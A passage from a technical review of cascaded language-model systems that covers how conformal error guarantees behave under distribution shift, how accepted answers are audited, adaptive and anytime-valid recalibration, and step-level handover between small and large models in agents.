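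| Small model accepts | 700, with 21 wrong (3.0%) | 850, with 23 wrong (2.7%) |
| Large model receives | 300 | 150 |
| Large model accepts | 200, with 12 wrong (6.0%) | 70, with 10 wrong (14.3%) |
| Human receives | 100 | 80 |

The large model's selective error rate has more than doubled because it no longer receives the easy queries. The two models together still make 33 errors, so the cascade is no worse overall. But if the designer had calibrated every stage to a 7% limit, as in Cascaded Selective Evaluation, the large model would now exceed that limit and the proof would no longer apply. The designer would have to recalibrate the updated stage and every stage after it.

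Conformal Cascade is easier to maintain when a model changes. Its bound for each stage counts all queries, including those that never reach the stage, so the designer only has to recalibrate the changed model.

Replacing the last model doesn't change which answers the earlier stages accept, but it changes the system error. During their pilot, Guo and colleagues replaced their top model, GPT-4-Turbo, with GPT-4o-mini for classification queries and didn't need to retrain the router.

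Recalibration can take little work if each calibration question has a single recorded right answer, because the designer only has to run the new model on the old questions. Open-ended answers need new human judgements. Each recalibration also has a chance of failing. With delta at 0.1, ten recalibrations could produce an average of one cascade that exceeds its error limit.

### How a 3% average can hide 10%

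Suppose a bank's cascade accepts 1,000 answers, 100 of them about mortgages. It gets 10 of the mortgage answers wrong and 20 of the other 900.

| Topic | Accepted answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Everything else | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |

The cascade meets its 5% error limit overall, but mortgage customers get wrong answers more than four times as often as everyone else. If the mortgage share of accepted answers rises above about 36%, the overall error rate exceeds 5%.

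Salem and colleagues tested a single threshold for all queries with a 10% limit. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the threshold broke the limit within at least one group in up to 47% of trials.

The usual fix is to calibrate each group separately, which takes more labels. If ten groups split a delta of 0.1 equally, each needs at least 90 accepted calibration answers with no errors to pass the exact binomial test at a 5% error limit. That is 900 answers in total, compared with 45 for a single test of the whole population. The designer also has to choose the groups in advance, and a subgroup within one of them can still have a high error rate.

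Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a hierarchy, such as topics divided by difficulty. Each query uses the threshold of the smallest group that can accept it. On ARC-Challenge, two of their three models had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of these two models still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

However, their proof has a gap. The method runs a binomial test on 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass one of these tests by luck, so the proof doesn't establish the stated confidence. Fixed-sequence testing within each group would fix this.

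### A mild shift and some harsher ones

Jung and colleagues tested whether the guarantee of Cascaded Selective Evaluation holds when the data changes after calibration. In each of 1,000 trials, they randomly split the chatbots in ChatArena into two sets, calibrated the judges on answers from one, and tested them on answers from the other.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
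|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

At each target, more than 90% of runs succeeded, as guaranteed. Coverage at the 85% target was 55.4% with the shift, compared with 63.2% without it. At the 90% target, the judges decided fewer than a third of the pairs.

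This was a mild shift. Only the chatbots being judged changed, while the judges, prompts and source of the questions stayed the same. Because the division was random, neither set was consistently newer or stronger. In practice, developers calibrate on old chatbots and then judge better ones, whose answers may be harder to tell apart. The test therefore supports the method for one kind of change, with one set of judges.

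The figures also look odd because fewer than one in ten runs in the table fall below 90% agreement. With an average of 90.1%, chance variation between test sets should put nearly half of the runs below 90%. This mismatch raises the same doubts about the implementation as the original experiments did.

Guo and colleagues found that queries from a different domain raised the rate of inadequate accepted answers to 8.1%, against a 5% target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds broke their limits in 15 of 25 configurations when the calibration and test data came from different dates or source documents. Oversampling high-risk examples by up to three times raised the share of failures from 8% to 56%.

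A shift in the population can raise the accepted-error risk by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new populations. This distance is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two. The bound holds because "the model accepts a wrong answer" is one such event. If the risk was 3% and the distance is 4 percentage points, the new risk is at most 7%.

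*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies language models that call software tools, proposes estimating this distance from logged calls and recalibrating when it gets too large. In its experiments, violations under frozen thresholds grew with the distance, while online recalibration kept them between 0.1% and 0.5%. But if the facts behind the right answers change, the error rate may rise without any visible change in the logged queries and scores.

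### The answers nobody checks

To notice a rise in the error rate, the operator needs to know which accepted answers are wrong. But in a cascade that ends with a human, the human labels only the deferred queries, because accepted answers go straight to users.

Human labels on deferred queries don't measure the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a cascade accepts the model's answers to 900 of 1,000 queries and sends the other 100 to people, who find that the model would have been wrong on 40. Errors among the 900 accepted answers could double from 27 to 54 without any change in the human labels. User complaints are a poor substitute for checking accepted answers, because users often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

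The remedy is to audit a random share of accepted answers. If each answer has the same known chance of selection, the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the error rate among all accepted answers.

If a cascade receives 5,000 queries a day and accepts 4,500, auditing 2% of the accepted answers gives about 90 audits a day. If the true error rate is 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 audits, or about 12 days.

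The exact binomial test certifies a 5% limit, with delta at 0.1, if at most 40 of 1,000 audited answers are wrong. A cascade with a true error rate of 3% passes about 97% of the time, compared with the 59% calculated earlier for 300 answers.

Guo and colleagues had two experts audit 500 randomly chosen responses from their pilot. The experts rated 13 (2.6%) unacceptable and another 32 (6.4%) marginal. An exact binomial bound with delta at 0.1 puts the true unacceptable rate below about 3.8%.

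#### Auditing some answers more than others

The operator may want to audit risky groups more often. Suppose mortgage questions make up a tenth of the 4,500 answers accepted each day, and the error rates are the same as in the earlier example. The operator audits one in ten mortgage answers and one in 90 of the others, which gives 45 audits a day for each group. After ten days, the auditors have found about 45 errors in 450 mortgage answers and about 10 in 450 other answers.

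The raw error rate is 55/900, or 6.1%, about twice the true rate, because mortgage answers are over-represented in the sample. To correct this, the operator weights each error by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a mortgage error counts 10 times and any other error 90 times. The estimate is then (45 × 10 + 10 × 90) / 45,000 = 3%.

A model that grades answers can reduce the number of human audits needed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard method. The model predicts the result for every case, and humans label a random sample to correct its average error. If the model predicts an error rate of 2% and the weighted audits show that this is one percentage point too low, the estimate is 3%. A poor grader makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as the audit probabilities are fixed beforehand and the audits are drawn independently.

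### Repairs and what they assume

#### Reweighting for a known shift

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, they may still be able to use the old calibration data by reweighting it. Suppose mortgage questions have grown from 10% to 30% of accepted answers. Each mortgage answer in the calibration set gets a weight of 3, and each other answer gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The weighted error rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.2%, or about 4.6%, instead of 3%.

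Reweighting assumes that the error rate *within* each group hasn't changed. It can't correct for a model update or for a topic missing from the calibration set. It also makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 1,000 calibration answers give about the same precision as 690 unweighted ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which develops an abstention method for decision models built on language models, lists weighted methods like this one, methods for changes in how often each answer is the right one, and adaptive methods.

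#### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data whose distribution changes over time. Applied to a cascade, the method raises the threshold after each accepted error and lowers it after every other query. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, an accepted error raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and any other query lowers it by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

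After 10,000 queries, the threshold has moved by 0.01 × (errors − 1,000). The threshold can't rise much above 1, because the model would then accept nothing and make no accepted errors. Errors can therefore exceed 1,000 by only about 100, so the accepted-error risk over the whole period is at most about 11%. This holds for any sequence of queries and any changes to the model.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate, so a week with many errors can follow several with few. It also requires the operator to learn whether each accepted answer was right, which a deployed cascade doesn't show.

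In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, fixed thresholds exceeded the risk limit in 15 of 25 configurations, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in only one. The adaptive method did not help when thresholds set on one data set were applied to queries from another, and both methods failed in 14 of 16 runs. The average risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%, against a limit of 10%, and the few runs that met the limit abstained on almost every query.

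#### Learning from spot checks

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to missing labels. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence is below the threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest.

With a 5% spot-check rate, a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, the threshold changes as follows:

- If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 0.17. The division by 0.05 makes each discovered error stand for the 20 that it represents.
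- If the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, because the system is catching errors where it should.
- A correct decision leaves the threshold unchanged.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of the model's errors that escape review differs from the target by at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / expected number of model errors

With the settings above, the numerator is 120, so the share is within two percentage points of the target once the model has made 6,000 errors. The theorem holds for any data, including data that reacts to earlier audits, so it still applies when the model is updated or users adapt. However, it assumes that the expert always corrects an error, and the bound is weak when errors are rare.

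Limiting the share of the model's errors that get through is different from limiting the selective error rate. If the model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, a 10% target lets about 100 through. If an update doubles the model's errors to 2,000, about 200 get through. The guarantee still holds, but the system's error rate has risen from 1% to 2%.

#### Tests that the operator can check at any time

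An operator who audits continuously will want to check the results every week, but a test designed for one fixed sample isn't valid when repeated this way. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that repeating such a test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first rejection, raises the rate of false alarms. Ten weekly tests on separate data, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, have about a 65% chance of producing at least one.

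An anytime-valid test keeps the total chance of a false alarm within a set limit, however often the operator checks the results. One type, an e-process, works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. The operator starts with a stake of 1. After each randomly audited answer, the stake doubles if the answer was wrong and shrinks to 94.7% if it was right. At a 5% error rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this rule to evaluate language models.

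If the true error rate has risen to 10%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 145 audits, which is less than two days in the example above. If the rate has risen only to 6%, this bet tends to lose, and the alarm may never go off. A more cautious bet, designed for a 6% rate, would take about 3,000 audits, or a month.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applies anytime-valid testing to the decision to answer or abstain. Its experiments use 16 settings built from medical exam questions and GSM8K problems, each with the questions in a deliberately unfavourable order.

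| Method | Settings in which the limit broke | Settings in which it answered nothing | Average final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 | 16.0% |

The anytime-valid method never exceeded its error limit, but in nine settings it answered no questions. Adaptive conformal inference answered some questions in every setting but nearly always failed the test. The test is probably too strict for this method, because it seems to count a stream as a failure if the error rate ever exceeds the limit, while the method controls only the long-run average.

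*StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) extends Learn then Test to choose among several thresholds on streams where losses depend on earlier events. It replaces the fixed error rate with the chance of error at each decision, given everything known just before its outcome, averaged across decisions. That average describes the stream the designer observed, so applying it to next month's queries requires assuming that next month will be similar.

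Guo and colleagues used a simpler repair in their pilot. They recalibrated every week, and the rate of inadequate accepted answers stayed just within the 5% target. They don't expect weekly recalibration to be enough where conditions change faster. The pilot also revealed two kinds of failure their benchmark had missed: text misread from scanned documents and references to earlier parts of a conversation. The system deferred in both cases.

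### Agents that hand over between steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a calendar and then moving a meeting. At each step, a cascade can decide whether to accept the small model's next action or have a larger model choose it. These decisions break the assumptions behind calibration even if the world and the models stay the same.

The steps of one task depend on each other, so 400 steps from 100 tasks contain less information than 400 separate queries. Errors also alter later inputs. If the small model deletes the wrong meeting at step two, step three may start from a calendar unlike any in the calibration data. Changing the threshold also changes which actions the agent takes, and therefore which situations it meets later.

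*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) presents a step-level cascade called STEPGATE. A small model on the user's device proposes an action. A separate classifier then estimates the chance that the action will fail, using signals such as token probabilities, missing arguments, earlier errors and agreement among repeated samples. Depending on this estimate and the action's risk, the system carries out the action, checks it again locally or hands the step to a larger cloud model.

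In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters carried out 100 calendar, email, file and search tasks, averaging 4.1 steps each. The query-level router chose one model at the start of each task and kept it throughout.

| Method | Tasks completed | Correct actions | Actions by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48.0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Query-level router | 57.0% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
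| Random handover | 60.0% | 78.2% | 30.0% |
| Handover when samples disagree | 66.0% | 82.6% | 38.0% |
| STEPGATE | 69.0% | 84.0% | 30.0% |
| Large model only | 82.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

STEPGATE clearly beat the small model alone. Its 12-point lead over the query-level router was also statistically significant (p = 0.029), but its 9-point lead over random handover was not (95% interval: −0.6 to 18.8 points). In a separate test of 52 single-step tasks, the small model completed 67.3%, the large model completed 92.3%, and STEPGATE completed 82.7% while handing over 30.8% of steps.

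The main results also show how strongly steps depend on each other. If each action had an independent 84% chance of success, the agent would get all four or so actions right in about half of the tasks. It completed 69%, so either its mistakes cluster in certain tasks or it can recover from some mistakes.

Younesi states that STEPGATE's calibration gives no finite-sample bound on error and that its thresholds can fail on a given sample. Hao and colleagues' router has such a bound, but their proof assumes that queries are exchangeable, and the steps of a task are not exchangeable. Whether a step counts as a failure can also depend on what the next model does with the result.

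Younesi suggests calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps, as KnowNo does for robots. The designer would freeze the entire system, run it on fresh tasks, and count each task as one success or failure. STEPGATE failed on 31 of its 100 held-out tasks. If those were a random sample of users' tasks, an exact binomial test with delta at 0.1 would put its true failure rate below about 38%.
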